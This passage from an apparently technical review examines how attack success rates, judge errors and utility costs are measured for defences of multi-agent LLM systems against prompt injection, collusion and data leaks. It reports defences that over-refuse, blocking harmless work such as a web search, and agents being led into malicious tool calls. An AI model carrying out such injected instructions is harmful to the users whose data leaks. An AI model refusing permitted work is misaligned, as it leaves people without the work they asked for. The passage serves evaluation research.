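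Such errors can distort a comparison between one agent and several. Suppose attacks truly succeed 10% of the time against both, and the judge catches 90% of those successes. If it wrongly flags 5% of failed attacks in the single agent's short records but 15% in the long multi-agent ones, the measured success rates are 13.5% and 22.5%. The multi-agent system looks far more vulnerable only because its records are harder to read. The bias could also go the other way. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which measured attack success fell as responses got longer, plausibly because the judge's errors changed with length.

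There is little direct evidence on how well judges handle multi-agent records. In *TAMAS*, Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues (2025) attacked systems of four agents built on ten models, the newest from 2025, and compared their automatic labels with human labels on 140 records. The labels used the same four-level scale as Arora and colleagues. For some attacks, a program searched the record for a call to the attacker's tool. GPT-4o judged effects that a program can't easily detect.

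They report the F1 score for each attack, which combines the share of flagged cases that are correct with the share of true cases that the judge finds:

| Attack | What counts as success | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction planted in the user's request | Call to a malicious tool | 100% |
| Instruction planted in a tool's output | Call to a malicious tool | 100% |
| False claim of authority | Call to the requested tool | 90% |
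| Two agents colluding | Coordinated malicious outcome | 90% |
| One agent returning false results | Misleading output or failed task | 80% |
| Agents contradicting one another | Harmful output or failed task | 75% |

The automatic labels scored an average of 89.17% against the human ones, and matched them best where success was a specific tool call. The two lowest scores are for attacks where a failed task can count as a successful attack, so the judge has to decide why the task failed. If the 140 records were spread evenly across the attacks, each score rests on only about 23 records.

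An F1 score also can't be used in the correction formula, because it doesn't separate missed successes from false alarms. Suppose 30 of 100 attacks truly succeeded. A judge that finds 18 of them and raises no false alarms has an F1 score of 75%, and so does one that finds all 30 but also counts 20 failed attacks as successes. The first judge gives an attack success rate of 18% and the second gives 50%.

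In *AgentLeak*, experts checked a sample of the flagged leaks and found that most of the flags were right, but this check did not measure how many leaks the detector missed.

Studies can avoid using a language-model judge by checking what the agents did. *DUMA-Bench* uses programs to check the final state of the environment in all 35 tasks, such as whether the agent issued a refund without verifying the customer. In nine tasks GPT-4o also judges what the agent wrote, because disclosing a passport number in a reply, for example, does not change the environment. These nine tasks have 37 written conditions in total, about four each, and the agent must satisfy every condition in a task to pass. If the judge wrongly marked each condition as failed 5% of the time, independently, a faultless agent would fail a task with four conditions 18.5% of the time.

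*SkillSafetyBench* also relies on programs, and Jin and colleagues compared them with a GPT-5.5 judge that could not see the programs' verdicts. The two methods agreed on 92.9% to 94.2% of the 155 cases for each of three agents. The programs require explicit evidence of a specific kind, while the model can recognise the same unsafe act in a looser form. For the agent with the fewest successful attacks, the methods disagreed on nine of the 155 cases, which is a large number relative to the 24 successes that the programs counted. The test involved single agents, so agreement may be lower on records of multiple agents.

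### Only the runs where the task was completed

Jin and colleagues report one attack success rate for all 155 cases and another for only those in which the agent fully completed the user's task. The agents are combinations of a command-line tool and a model:

| Agent | All 155 cases | Completed tasks only |
|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 41.8% | 34.8% (23 of 66) |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 44.5% | 36.7% (22 of 60) |
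| Codex, GLM-5.1 | 50.3% | 53.6% (30 of 56) |
| Codex, MiniMax-M2.7 | 33.5% | 44.4% (12 of 27) |
| Claude Code, Opus 4.6 | 15.5% | 24.2% (15 of 62) |
| Claude Code, GLM-5.1 | 33.5% | 39.7% (23 of 58) |
| Claude Code, MiniMax-M2.7 | 34.2% | 38.7% (12 of 31) |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3 Flash | 48.4% | 39.3% (24 of 61) |
| Kimi Code CLI, Kimi K2.5 | 49.7% | 45.8% (22 of 48) |

Counting only completed tasks instead of all cases lowers the attack success rate for four agents and raises it for five, so no fixed adjustment converts one column to the other. Codex with MiniMax-M2.7 looks safer than Codex with GPT-5.5 over all cases but less safe over completed tasks. The completed-task result is uncertain, since a 95% interval for 12 successes in 27 cases runs from about 28% to 63%.

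The attack success rate among completed tasks shows how often an attack succeeded even though the user got what they asked for. Such attacks are harder to notice, and a high rate rules out that attacks succeed only when the agent is failing anyway. But this rate is a poor measure of overall attack success, because attacks affect which tasks the agent completes and therefore which cases are counted. On a subset of 60 cases, Codex with GPT-5.4 completed 50.0% of the tasks without an attack and 31.7% under attack.

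Making an attack more disruptive can lower its reported success rate when only completed tasks are counted. For example, if an attack succeeds in half of all runs and always ruins the user's task when it does, its success rate among completed tasks is 0%. The agents in the table also completed different tasks, so their rates in the second column are based on different cases.

### Interrupted runs and attacks that never arrive

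Crashed and interrupted runs raise a similar problem. Leaving out the consultancy's 20 timed-out runs raised its rate only from 8% to 10%, but the rate would have been 28% if all 20 had ended in a leak. Leaving them out is safe only if the timeouts are unrelated to the attack, but a long planted text could cause a timeout.

In *SkillSafetyBench*, the model's provider stopped some Codex runs with GPT-5.5 because it suspected a cybersecurity risk, and the benchmark recorded the attack as not observed in those runs. This occurred only in the category of attacks on the software that the agent runs, where attacks succeeded in three of 26 cases with GPT-5.5 and eight of 26 with GPT-5.4. Some of that difference may be due to the provider's filter and not the model. A firm that buys the filtered service still benefits from the filter, but a firm that wants to know how the model behaves without it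 would need to repeat the stopped runs with the filter off.

Some attacks never reach an agent. Suppose the consultancy's researcher opens the attacker's web page in 60 of 100 runs, and the attacker's goal is achieved in 12 of those 60. The success rate is 12% over all runs and 20% over the runs in which an agent read the planted text. The 20% rate measures how the agents react to the attack, while the 12% rate also depends on how often they encounter it. A rule that keeps the researcher off unknown websites might cut the 12% rate to 6% and leave the 20% rate unchanged. A tester who reported only the 20% rate would then conclude that the rule did nothing.

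*DUMA-Bench* includes some tasks with no evident attack, such as a refund for a customer who has completed the identity check. Its attack success rate is one minus its pass rate, so failing one of these tasks appears to count as a successful attack, and passing one as a failed attack. The number of trials is unclear. Five runs of 35 tasks on 14 models would be 2,450 trials per setting, but the benchmark reports 1,960, which matches four runs.

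Researchers' choice of requests can also change the attack success rate. Beyer and colleagues list studies that used only 40, 50, 100 or 159 requests from larger sets, and find that many papers document the selection poorly or not at all. Some researchers keep the harder requests and others remove low-quality ones, which changes the true rate as well as the precision of the estimate. Even without such selection, 75 successes in 150 requests give a 95% confidence interval of 41.7% to 58.3%.

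Monteuuis and colleagues found that the attack success rate in the final test was 12 to 30 points higher when they kept only attack prompts that had received ten harmful verdicts in a row during preparation, instead of one.

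## Do studies that report a safety gain also report task performance and over-refusal?

If the consultancy instructed its planner to refuse every request, the agents would no longer read web pages, write notes or send mail, so every attack success rate from their 100 runs would fall to 0%. The clients would also stop getting briefings, but none of those rates measures that.

A defence can benefit from this effect without refusing everything. In the same 100 runs, the researcher passed protected material to the writer 60 times. A filter that blocked a third of all messages at random would stop about 20 of these, cutting the rate from 60% to 40%, but it would also block a third of the ordinary notes.

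Some studies measure whether a safety gain makes the system less useful, but many don't. In *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security*, Nie, Guo and colleagues (2026) reviewed 100 peer-reviewed papers published between January 2023 and March 2026 and recorded which measures each one used. Ten reported an attack success rate and eight reported how well a defence worked. Four measured the trade-off between utility and security, and three measured overhead, such as the extra time or computing that a defence needs. The four trade-off papers reported both an attack success rate and a defence result, so 40% of the papers with an attack success rate and half of those with a defence result also measured the trade-off.

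These shares are based on very few papers, and the survey covers agents that do security work, such as finding software vulnerabilities, rather than defences for multi-agent systems. The overall figure of 4% is low mainly because most of the 100 papers didn't test attacks on the agents. Still, Nie and colleagues warn that an overly restrictive defence "can appear secure simply because the agent stops doing useful work", and the other papers run this risk. One of their four positive examples is AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks and 629 security test cases, which checks both the user's task and the attacker's goal in the same environment.

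### Four kinds of cost

A defence can make a system less useful in several ways, and each needs its own test.

| Quantity | Cases to count | How the consultancy could lose out |
|---|---|---|
| Benign utility | Legitimate tasks with no attack | The writer has to ask permission so often that it never finishes the briefing |
| Utility under attack | Legitimate tasks during an attack | A filter removes the planted text and, with it, the facts about the supplier |
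| Refusal of harmless requests | Harmless requests | The planner refuses to research a supplier that was once fined for fraud |
| False alarms between agents | Harmless messages | A filter blocks the researcher's notes because they contain a phone number |

Refusing harmless requests lowers benign utility, but benign utility doesn't show how many requests the system refused. Suppose one version of the consultancy's system completes 75 of 100 harmless requests, refuses 10 and fails at 15, while another completes 75, refuses none and fails at 25. Both have a benign utility of 75%, but the first might improve if the firm relaxed a rule, while the second needs more capable agents.

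A false alarm may not affect benign utility. If the filter blocks the notes and the researcher resends them without the phone number, the client still gets a briefing, perhaps a minute later. If the researcher gives up, the task fails.

The choice of harmless tasks also affects whether a study detects over-refusal. A filter that blocks every message containing a customer's name does not lower the score on a set of school maths problems, because those messages never contain one. Testers need harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as a client asking the firm to mail him his own contact details. They still need ordinary tasks to show how the system performs on most of its work.

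When the attacker's aim is to make the task fail, utility under attack is also the measure of security.

### Different meanings of "utility"

Some studies that report utility don't measure whether the user got what they asked for. *Agent-Sentry* (2026), a defence that allows or blocks an agent's actions, defines its utility success rate as the share of harmless traces (records of an agent's runs) that it allows. This is 100% minus the false positive rate, so a defence that allowed everything would score 100% even if the agent failed at every task. The definition is reasonable for evaluating the defence by itself, but the result isn't comparable with a task completion rate.

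The denominator can also change within a paper. When *Agent-Sentry* analyzes the first two of its three decision layers, it calculates utility only over the traces that those layers resolved. Suppose the two layers allow 60 of 100 harmless traces, block five and leave 35 undecided. Utility is then 60 of 65, or 92.3%, although the layers allowed only 60% of the harmless traces. *Agent-Sentry* reports the undecided share in a separate column, which readers need to interpret the utility percentage.

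In the *TAMAS* benchmark, Kavathekar and colleagues measure what they call performance under no attack (PNA). They gave the systems 100 harmless tasks, 20 in each of five fields, and checked which of the required tools the agents called:

$$\text{PNA}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\text{required tools correctly called in task } i}{\text{tools required for task } i}\times 100$$

This measures benign utility but gives partial credit. Suppose a briefing requires web search, file search, drafting and mail tools. A run that uses all but the mail tool scores 75%, even though the client receives nothing. The score also doesn't distinguish between agents that refused to send the mail and agents that forgot to.

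*SAIGuard* (2026), a defence that intercepts suspicious messages before delivery, reports task accuracy next to the attack success rate. The published averages cover four attack types and four ways of connecting the agents, so the accuracy figure apparently measures utility under attack. A system could lose accuracy because the attack worked or because the defence interfered with the task. Attack-free runs with and without the defence would separate the two causes.

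*Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (2026), a study of trust between agents, reports outcomes in more detail, with separate records of wrongful actions the system carried out, abstention, safe progress and technical failures. Readers can therefore tell whether a system avoided a wrongful action by stopping or while continuing its work. The paper also warns that a difference without statistical significance doesn't show that two conditions are equivalent, which matters for claims that a defence does not make a system less useful. For example, if a system completes 80 of 100 harmless tasks without a defence and 75 of 100 with it, the difference is not significant, but the 95% interval runs from a gain of about seven points to a loss of about 17.

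### Six defences and what they cost

The next table covers six defence tests that report both a security result and some measure of the defence's drawbacks, such as lower task performance or over-refusal. It doesn't include every defence, and it leaves out tests that report only security results, so it can't show how common it is to report both. The first four defences come from work on multiple agents or on approving an agent's actions, and the last two were tested on single agents using tools or websites.

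Only two of the defences come from work already described: SecMAS, which picks one of several agents' answers, and the masking prototype in *AgentLeak*.

- *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) tests an architecture that controls which privileged actions an agent may execute. It compares this with models that approve their own actions.
- *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) presents EB-MAS, which accepts or rejects responses. The tests use 1,013 deceptive and 1,013 harmless cases.
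- Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *MCP Security Bench (MSB)*, test a defence called MCIP, a classifier that looks for risky tool use. MCP is the Model Context Protocol, a standard through which agents find and call outside tools.

| Defence | Security result | What the cost figure counts | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecMAS, compared with DecentLLMs | Wrong solutions under attack fall from 93% to 0% | Education tasks solved without an attack | 100% for both |
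| Masking in *AgentLeak* | Internal leakage falls from 31.5% to 2.4% | Tasks completed | Falls from 78.6% to 73.9% |
| Separation of duties | Successful bypasses fall from 89.8% to 7.7% | Harmless cases not executed | Rises from 3.3% to 11.1% |
| EB-MAS, lenient and strict settings | Deceptive cases accepted fall from 6.7% to 1.8% | Harmless cases blocked | Rises from 3.0% to 18.7% |
| MCIP | Attack success falls from 40.4% to 28.7% | User tasks completed under attack | Falls from 56.5% to 48.9% |
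| Instruction hierarchy in *WASP*, GPT-4o-mini | Completed attacks fall from 2.4% to 0.0% | User tasks completed under attack | Falls from 75.0% to 29.8% |

Five of the six gains came with a loss of usefulness. The exception, SecMAS, shows that a loss isn't inevitable, though its tasks were easy enough for the undefended system to solve them all. The figures in the last column can't be ranked because they count different things, such as blocked cases and unfinished tasks, which may affect the user very differently. The loss in *WASP* also reflects other differences between the two setups.

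In the separation-of-duties study, attempts to bypass the rules succeeded in 53 of 59 cases against the baseline and nine of 117 against the new architecture, a difference far too large to be due to chance. The effect on harmless cases is much less certain, and a small difference in counting can change it. Six of 54 harmless cases failed to execute under the architecture (95% interval about 5% to 22%), compared with one of 30 under the baseline (about 1% to 17%).

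*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* ran each baseline case five times and took the majority result, but ran each case only once under the architecture. The majority results made the baseline look much less obstructive than the architecture. Counted by individual call, however, the baseline model, Claude Opus 5, failed to execute 18 of 150 harmless calls, or 12.0%, slightly more than the architecture's 11.1%. Those 18 include unreadable responses, and only two were explicit refusals. The paper warns that the two percentages are not comparable and that it didn't test both systems at the same level of usability.

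EB-MAS comes closer to such a test by first fixing a maximum rate of false blocks. The researchers set the defence's threshold on one part of the harmless cases and froze it before testing the attacks. With a 5% limit, the defence accepted 68 of the 1,013 deceptive cases (6.71%) and blocked 15 of the 507 harmless cases not used to set the threshold (2.96%). With a 25% limit, it accepted 1.78% of the deceptive cases but blocked 18.74% of the harmless ones.

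Which setting is better depends on how common deception is. In a hypothetical workload of 10,000 cases, 100 of them deceptive, the strict setting stops about five more deceptive cases than the lenient one but blocks about 1,560 more harmless ones, or over 300 for each extra deceptive case stopped. If half of the 10,000 are deceptive, the strict setting blocks about three more harmless cases for each extra deceptive case stopped. The test set contains equal numbers of deceptive and harmless cases, which is useful for measuring the two error rates but resembles few ordinary workloads.

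A larger harmless set also gives a more precise estimate of the false-block rate. An earlier version of the EB-MAS test used 100 harmless cases. If a defence wrongly blocks two of 100, its true false-block rate could plausibly be from 0.6% to 7%. In the larger set, a fixed version of EB-MAS wrongly blocked 25 of 1,013 cases, or 2.5%, with a plausible range of about 1.7% to 3.6%.

In MCIP, the defence correctly flagged the attack but still lowered utility under attack, because its intervention could keep the user's task from being completed. Some attacks ask the agent to supply information that a tool doesn't need. If the defence blocks that information, the tool may fail because a value is missing. Zhang and colleagues suggest cleaning the value before passing it on, instead of blocking it.

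Kachuee and colleagues also found defences that lost utility in their *MAS-Guard* tests.

### The multi-agent security tax

The best-known name for this trade-off comes from *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, a 2025 AAAI conference paper by Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues. They simulated agents working together on a shared goal while an attacker controlled one of them. Malicious instructions could spread from that agent to the others. They tested two versions of a general safety instruction and two "vaccines", which gave agents false memories of having handled malicious input safely. The defences reduced the spread of malicious instructions and the number that agents carried out, but tended to make the agents worse at collaborating.

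*A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) uses the term more broadly, for cases where stronger controls and monitoring reduce harmful behaviour but also degrade collaboration and task performance. The experiment tested four defences that all work by making agents more wary, so it does not show that every defence has such a side effect, although the word "tax" can suggest otherwise. A rule that only the writer may send mail would not necessarily make the consultancy's agents trust one another less.

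Losses of this kind are also hard to detect. When a filter blocks a message, the system can log it, and a tester can count the false alarms. When a "vaccinated" writer ignores a legitimate correction from the planner, there is no blocked message to count. A tester can discover the loss only by checking whether the agents still complete tasks that require them to follow one another's instructions.

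### How false alarms accumulate

False alarms add up over a run in the same way as harmful messages. If a filter wrongly blocks 2% of harmless messages, independently of one another, the share of harmless 20-message runs that it interrupts is

$$1-(1-0.02)^{20}=33.2\%$$

For other false-alarm rates and run lengths, the share is:

| False-alarm rate per harmless message | Four messages | 20 messages | 50 messages |
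|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 2.0% | 9.5% | 22.2% |
| 2% | 7.8% | 33.2% | 63.6% |
| 5% | 18.5% | 64.2% | 92.3% |

The consultancy's ordinary runs contain four messages between agents, so a filter that wrongly blocks 2% of messages would interrupt about one run in 13. In a larger system with 50 messages per run, the same filter would interrupt most harmless runs. To interrupt fewer than 5% of harmless 20-message runs, the filter would have to wrongly block no more than about 0.26% of messages.

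These figures overstate the loss if false alarms cluster in a few runs, as harmful messages can. Agents may also recover from a false alarm by rephrasing the message. If they recovered from half of all false alarms, the share of runs with at least one lasting blockage would fall from 33.2% to 18.2%. A tester can avoid guessing by reporting the share of harmless runs interrupted and the share that still finish, along with the false-alarm rate per message.

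Some defences flag agents instead of messages. Yang and colleagues place BlindGuard and GUARDIAN in this group, alongside *G-Safeguard*. A false alarm could isolate a healthy agent. If a defence had a 2% chance of wrongly flagging each of eight agents in each of three rounds, and the errors were independent, it would flag at least one healthy agent in 38.4% of harmless runs. Losing one might matter little if the agents were interchangeable, but in the consultancy, isolating the writer would stop every briefing.

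*G-Safeguard* has been tested on five models against attacks on prompts, tools and memory, with agents connected in chains, trees, stars and random networks. Tests this varied are good evidence about its effect on attacks, but attack success rates can't show how often it would isolate a healthy agent. Measuring that requires runs without attacks on the same networks.

A detector's precision (the share of flagged messages that are harmful) doesn't answer the question either, because it depends on how many of the test messages are harmful. *SAIGuard* reports precision for hazardous messages, along with recall (the share of harmful messages that the detector flags) and the F1 score that combines them, which are useful measures of detection.

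Suppose a filter flags 90% of harmful messages and 2% of harmless ones. In a test with 500 of each, it flags 450 harmful messages and ten harmless ones, so its precision (the share of flagged messages that are harmful) is 97.8%. In a working system where ten of every 1,000 messages are harmful, it flags nine harmful messages and about 20 harmless ones, so its precision is about 31%. A reader who knows the detection rate and the false-alarm rate can calculate the precision for any mix of messages, but a precision figure alone applies only to the mix in the test.

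### Combining safety and utility in one score

Some benchmarks try to prevent an inactive system from looking good by combining safety and utility in one number. In *TAMAS*, the first step is a safety score for each attack. It uses the percentages of runs at the four levels that Arora and colleagues also used, from immediate refusal (A₁) through delayed refusal (A₂) and unfinished compliance (A₃) to a successful attack (A₄):

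$$\text{Safety}=A_1+0.5\,A_2-0.5\,A_3-A_4$$

The result lies between −100 and 100. Kavathekar and colleagues rescale it to a range from 0 to 100 and average it over the six attacks. They then combine this average with PNA to get the Effective Robustness Score (ERS), the harmonic mean of the two:

$$\text{ERS}=\frac{2\cdot\text{Safety}\cdot\text{PNA}}{\text{Safety}+\text{PNA}}$$

The harmonic mean is pulled towards the lower of the two numbers. A system with perfect safety that does no useful work scores 0, whereas an ordinary average would give it 50.

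The safety part of the score is also flawed, because it gives a system credit for failing at a harmful task it did not refuse. Before rescaling, a system that never refuses but always fails to complete the task scores −50, while one that always completes it scores −100.

The rescaling is also unclear. For GPT-4 with a central coordinator, the published percentages average −67 over the six attacks. Converting this from a scale of −100 to 100 to a scale of 0 to 100 would give 16.4, but the published safety score is 35.36. Kavathekar and colleagues say they applied the rescaling "over each attack", so they probably used the lowest and highest scores observed for each attack. If so, a system's safety score could change just because researchers added another system to the comparison.

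Kavathekar and colleagues describe ERS as reflecting how well a system stays functional and secure under adversarial conditions, but they measure its utility component in runs without an attack. A system could therefore have a high ERS even if it abandoned the user's task whenever an attack occurred, as long as it refused the attacker's requests and did excellent work when there was no attack.

Net Resilient Performance (NRP), the score in *MCP Security Bench*, uses utility under attack instead. Zhang and colleagues define it as

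$$\text{NRP}=\text{PUA}\cdot(1-\text{ASR})$$

where PUA, performance under attack, is the share of user tasks completed while the attack is under way. They check this by whether the agent called the necessary harmless tools. They chose PUA because some attacks create situations that don't exist in normal conditions, for example by tempting the agent to choose a malicious tool over a similar genuine one. Performance without an attack would say little about how an agent handles that choice.

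NRP equals the share of runs in which the user's task succeeds and the attack fails only if the two events are independent. In the tests without a defence, GPT-5 had a PUA of 84.33% and an attack success rate of 37.17%, which gives an NRP of 52.99%. If both rates cover the same runs, the actual share could be anywhere from 47.2% to 62.8%, and counting those runs directly would give the exact figure.

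The MCIP results show why an average NRP needs its parts beside it. The average over ten models rose only from 33.70% to 34.88% with the defence, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that it struggles to improve overall performance because it tends to reject too much. The models differ widely, though:

| Model | Attack success rate | Utility under attack | NRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 47.23% to 24.04% | 51.15% to 48.34% | 26.99% to 36.71% |
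| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 60.94% to 45.63% | 86.37% to 71.01% | 33.74% to 38.61% |
| GPT-5 | 37.17% to 33.35% | 84.33% to 70.11% | 52.99% to 46.73% |

In each cell, the first figure is without the defence and the second is with it. Qwen3 8B became much harder to attack and lost little utility. GPT-5 lost 14 points of utility while attack success fell by less than four points, so its NRP got worse. The NRP rose for seven of the ten models and fell for three, so the small average improvement would mislead a firm running GPT-5.

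### Opposite systems with the same score

Neither formula distinguishes a cautious system that does little work from a productive one that is easy to attack. The table applies both formulas to three invented systems, assuming that the safety score is the share of attacks resisted and that each system completes the same share of tasks with and without an attack.

| System | Attacks resisted | Tasks completed | ERS | NRP |
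|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 30% | 45 | 27% |
| B | 30% | 90% | 45 | 27% |
| C | 50% | 50% | 50 | 25% |

Systems A and B have identical scores on both measures. If the consultancy used A, most of its clients wouldn't get a briefing. If it used B, nine in ten would, but seven in ten attacks would succeed. System C ranks first by ERS and last by NRP, so the ranking also depends on which formula the tester uses.

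Something similar occurs in the *TAMAS* results. In a setup where the agents take turns in a fixed order, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite had a safety score of 54.46 and a PNA of 17.00, while Qwen3 8B had 18.49 and 59.9. Their ERS values were 25.91 and 28.26, so a reader who saw only ERS would think the two systems were much alike.

A high ERS can also reflect gains in both of its parts. Llama 3.1 8B scored 22.29 in the same setup and 80.70 in CrewAI, a different framework where agents received their tasks in advance. Kavathekar and colleagues attribute its strong CrewAI results largely to more refusals. Its PNA also rose, from 56.95 to 72.18, which rules out a general collapse in usefulness, but only a test of borderline harmless requests would show whether the model had become too cautious with those.

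A combined score can help someone choose between systems when neither is better on every measure. In Zhang and colleagues' example, GPT-4o-mini completed more user tasks under attack than Llama 3.3 70B (71.96% against 60.98%), but more attacks on it succeeded (58.56% against 46.61%). Llama scored higher on NRP, the combined score, at 32.55% against 29.82%.

In 100 attacked tasks, GPT-4o-mini completes about 11 more tasks and is successfully attacked about 12 more times, so it is the better choice only for someone who values a completed task slightly more than avoiding a successful attack. That preference could be sensible if an attack merely makes the agent print a harmless word, but not if it sends out the consultancy's customer list. The result also depends on every task being under attack. In a system that attackers rarely reach, performance on ordinary tasks, which NRP doesn't include,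 would matter much more.

Yang and colleagues advise reporting benign task utility separately from security outcomes. Readers can then combine the two figures with any formula or weights, but they can't recover the separate figures from a combined score alone. An ERS of 45 could come from system A, system B or one that scores 45 on both measures, and a firm that handles customer data would probably reject at least one of them.

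## Can figures from different papers be compared, ranked or averaged?

Ranking attack success rates from different papers is meaningful only if the papers counted the same event as a success.

Yang and colleagues reviewed 197 works on multi-agent systems, 44 of which mainly evaluate security. ASR was the most common security measure, yet only 13 of the 44 calculated it in their own tests, and another only recorded rates from other sources. A table ranking these works by their own ASR results would therefore leave out about 70% of them, even if they all defined ASR the same way.

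The 13 works use different units and success conditions because they study different attacks. Yang and colleagues conclude that the rates can be directly compared, ranked or pooled only if their definitions match, since equal percentages may describe different events. Their table of the 44 works lists the attackers and kind of evidence in each, but not the unit or success rule behind each ASR, so readers can't tell how many of the 13 rates have matching definitions.

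Studies also differ in how much of a run they examine. Twenty examined the full record, 20 examined the messages or actions of individual agents, two relied on the outcome of each run, and two relied on the final output. Even if two papers define success as "private data leaked", a tester who reads only final outputs can report a much lower rate than one who also reads the messages, as the *AgentLeak* results showed.

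Yang and colleagues add that a rate measured at the end of a run counts an attack that stopped at the first agent the same as one that spread across several agents before something blocked it.

Converting one paper's rate into another's unit requires details that many papers omit. Of the 44 works, 38 describe how the agents are connected and 32 identify the model, but only 18 give the exact number of agents.

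### Six definitions under one name

The same problem arises within a single paper when it averages results over several benchmarks. Kachuee and colleagues compared their defence, MAS-Guard, with eight others on six benchmarks and reported one overall ASR for each defence. They kept each benchmark's own success rule where it fitted their general definition of success, that the attacker achieves the malicious objective.

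Four of the benchmarks, *TAMAS*, *AgentLeak*, ACIArena and OmniLeak, involve several agents. ACIArena sets coding and maths tasks for 34 configurations of multi-agent systems. In OmniLeak, one agent queries a database and another sends notifications. Kachuee and colleagues rebuilt OmniLeak because its original developers had released no code or data. The other two benchmarks test single agents. Agent Security Bench (ASB) tests whether an agent can be made to call a malicious tool, and OverThink tests whether a model can be made to reason at needless length before it answers a question.

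| Benchmark | What the "attack success rate" measures | Attack cases | Share of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACIArena | Mean score from the benchmark's attack verifier | 1,000 | 15.1% |
| TAMAS | Cases in which the target tool runs or a judge finds that the attacker succeeded | 355 | 5.4% |
| AgentLeak | Cases with a leak in any of four channels | 666 | 10.1% |
| OmniLeak | Mean severity of exposure, from 0 to 1 | 1,000 | 15.1% |
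| OverThink | Cases that use at least twice as many reasoning tokens as a clean run, and at least 256 more | 2,324 | 35.1% |
| ASB | Cases in which the malicious tool runs | 1,270 | 19.2% |

The OmniLeak figure depends on how severe each leak is, so it isn't a share of cases. With Grok-4.3 and no defence, it was 16.3%, which could mean 163 complete leaks in 1,000 cases or 326 leaks of half that severity. An OverThink attack can succeed even if the answer is correct. A success that adds 256 output tokens costs about a third of a cent at $12 per million, the price Kachuee and colleagues used to estimate their own costs, but it counts as much in the average as a run in which an agent sends out somebody's medical record.

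Kachuee and colleagues list this as a limitation. They call ASR an "umbrella term" that they chose to simplify the experiments, and warn readers not to treat the results as weighted by severity or as an absolute measure of real-world harm. Their abstract, however, gives only the combined result, a 71.5% to 86.3% reduction in overall ASR.

### Which benchmarks go into the average

The overall rate weights each benchmark by its number of attack cases, n:

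$$\text{ASR}_{\text{overall}}=\frac{\sum_b n_b\,\text{ASR}_b}{\sum_b n_b}$$

The six benchmarks have 6,615 attack cases, of which OverThink supplies 2,324 (35%). The next table gives the results for agents running on GPT-5.6-Terra. FIDES is an existing defence that lets the planning agent handle references to untrusted content but hides the content itself. The last row is calculated from the published rates and case numbers, and Kachuee and colleagues do not report it. The same calculation reproduces their overall rates.

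| | No defence | MAS-Guard | FIDES |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACIArena | 24.0% | 11.0% | 1.2% |
| AgentLeak | 23.1% | 5.0% | 0.0% |
| OmniLeak | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| TAMAS | 7.6% | 2.5% | 8.5% |
| ASB | 44.6% | 13.2% | 39.3% |
| OverThink | 34.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| All six benchmarks | 27.1% | 4.8% | 8.2% |
| The four multi-agent benchmarks | 14.0% | 5.0% | 1.4% |

MAS-Guard has the lower rate over all six benchmarks, but FIDES has the lower rate over the four that involve several agents. The same reversal occurs with the other two models in the study. Over those four benchmarks, the rates for MAS-Guard and FIDES are 4.1% and 3.2% on Muse-Glimmer-30B, and 13.6% and 4.0% on Grok-4.3.

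Most of the reversal is due to ASB, where FIDES did little to stop the attacks. ASB makes up 30% of the cases, excluding OverThink. If it made up less than about 12%, FIDES would have the lower average. Weighting every benchmark equally doesn't settle which defence has the lower average, because MAS-Guard does over six benchmarks (5.3% against 8.2% for FIDES) and FIDES does over four (2.4% against 4.6% for MAS-Guard).

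Including OverThink doesn't change the order of these two defences, because both reduced its attacks to zero, but it does change the order of others. Delimiter, which marks outside text as untrusted, has a lower overall rate than ToolSafe, a model that checks tool calls (9.0% against 10.6%). Without OverThink, ToolSafe has the lower rate (8.7% against 13.5%).

The overall attack success rate makes two undefended models look similar, at 30.6% for Muse-Glimmer-30B and 30.9% for Grok-4.3. But the OverThink attacks succeeded 36.6% of the time against Muse-Glimmer and never against Grok. On the other five benchmarks, the rate was 27.3% for Muse-Glimmer and 47.7% for Grok.

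The drop from 27.1% to 4.8% means about 1,470 fewer successful attacks, about 1,200 of them on the two single-agent benchmarks. This is good evidence that MAS-Guard protects single agents. On the multi-agent benchmarks, however, the attack success rate fell from 14.0% to 5.0%, a 64% reduction, compared with the reported 82% overall.

The reported margins of error don't cover any of this. Kachuee and colleagues give FIDES's overall rate as 8.2%, plus or minus 0.7 points. That margin reflects the limited number of cases, but dropping two benchmarks changes the rate by almost seven points.

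An average like this would be useful to a firm if the weights matched the attacks it expects and each success did it about the same harm. The consultancy mainly fears losing its customer list, so it would have no reason to give wasted reasoning a third of the weight. It could weight the failures by severity, but any severity score requires a published scale.

### Which defences kept their utility

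Kachuee and colleagues set a minimum for benign utility so that a defence can't score well by doing nothing. A defence passes if its benign utility is at least the lower bound of the undefended system's 95% confidence interval. For GPT-5.6-Terra, the undefended system scored 50.0%, plus or minus 2.1 points, so the minimum is 47.9%.

| Defence | Overall ASR | Benign utility | Meets the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
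| MAS-Guard | 4.8% | 48.4% | Yes |
| FIDES | 8.2% | 43.3% | No |
| Delimiter | 9.0% | 45.1% | No |
| ToolSafe | 10.6% | 40.5% | No |
| AgentDoG | 13.0% | 25.5% | No |
| AgentDoG-1.5 | 19.1% | 37.7% | No |
| LlamaFirewall | 22.1% | 48.5% | Yes |
| Sandwich | 26.3% | 50.1% | Yes |
| ACI-Sentinel | 27.8% | 47.2% | No |

This table supports the case for MAS-Guard, because the other two defences that met the minimum stopped few attacks. AgentDoG, which audits an agent's actions, halved utility. In one harmless test, it blocked a web search for the name of the Zodiac killer, and the agent gave no answer.

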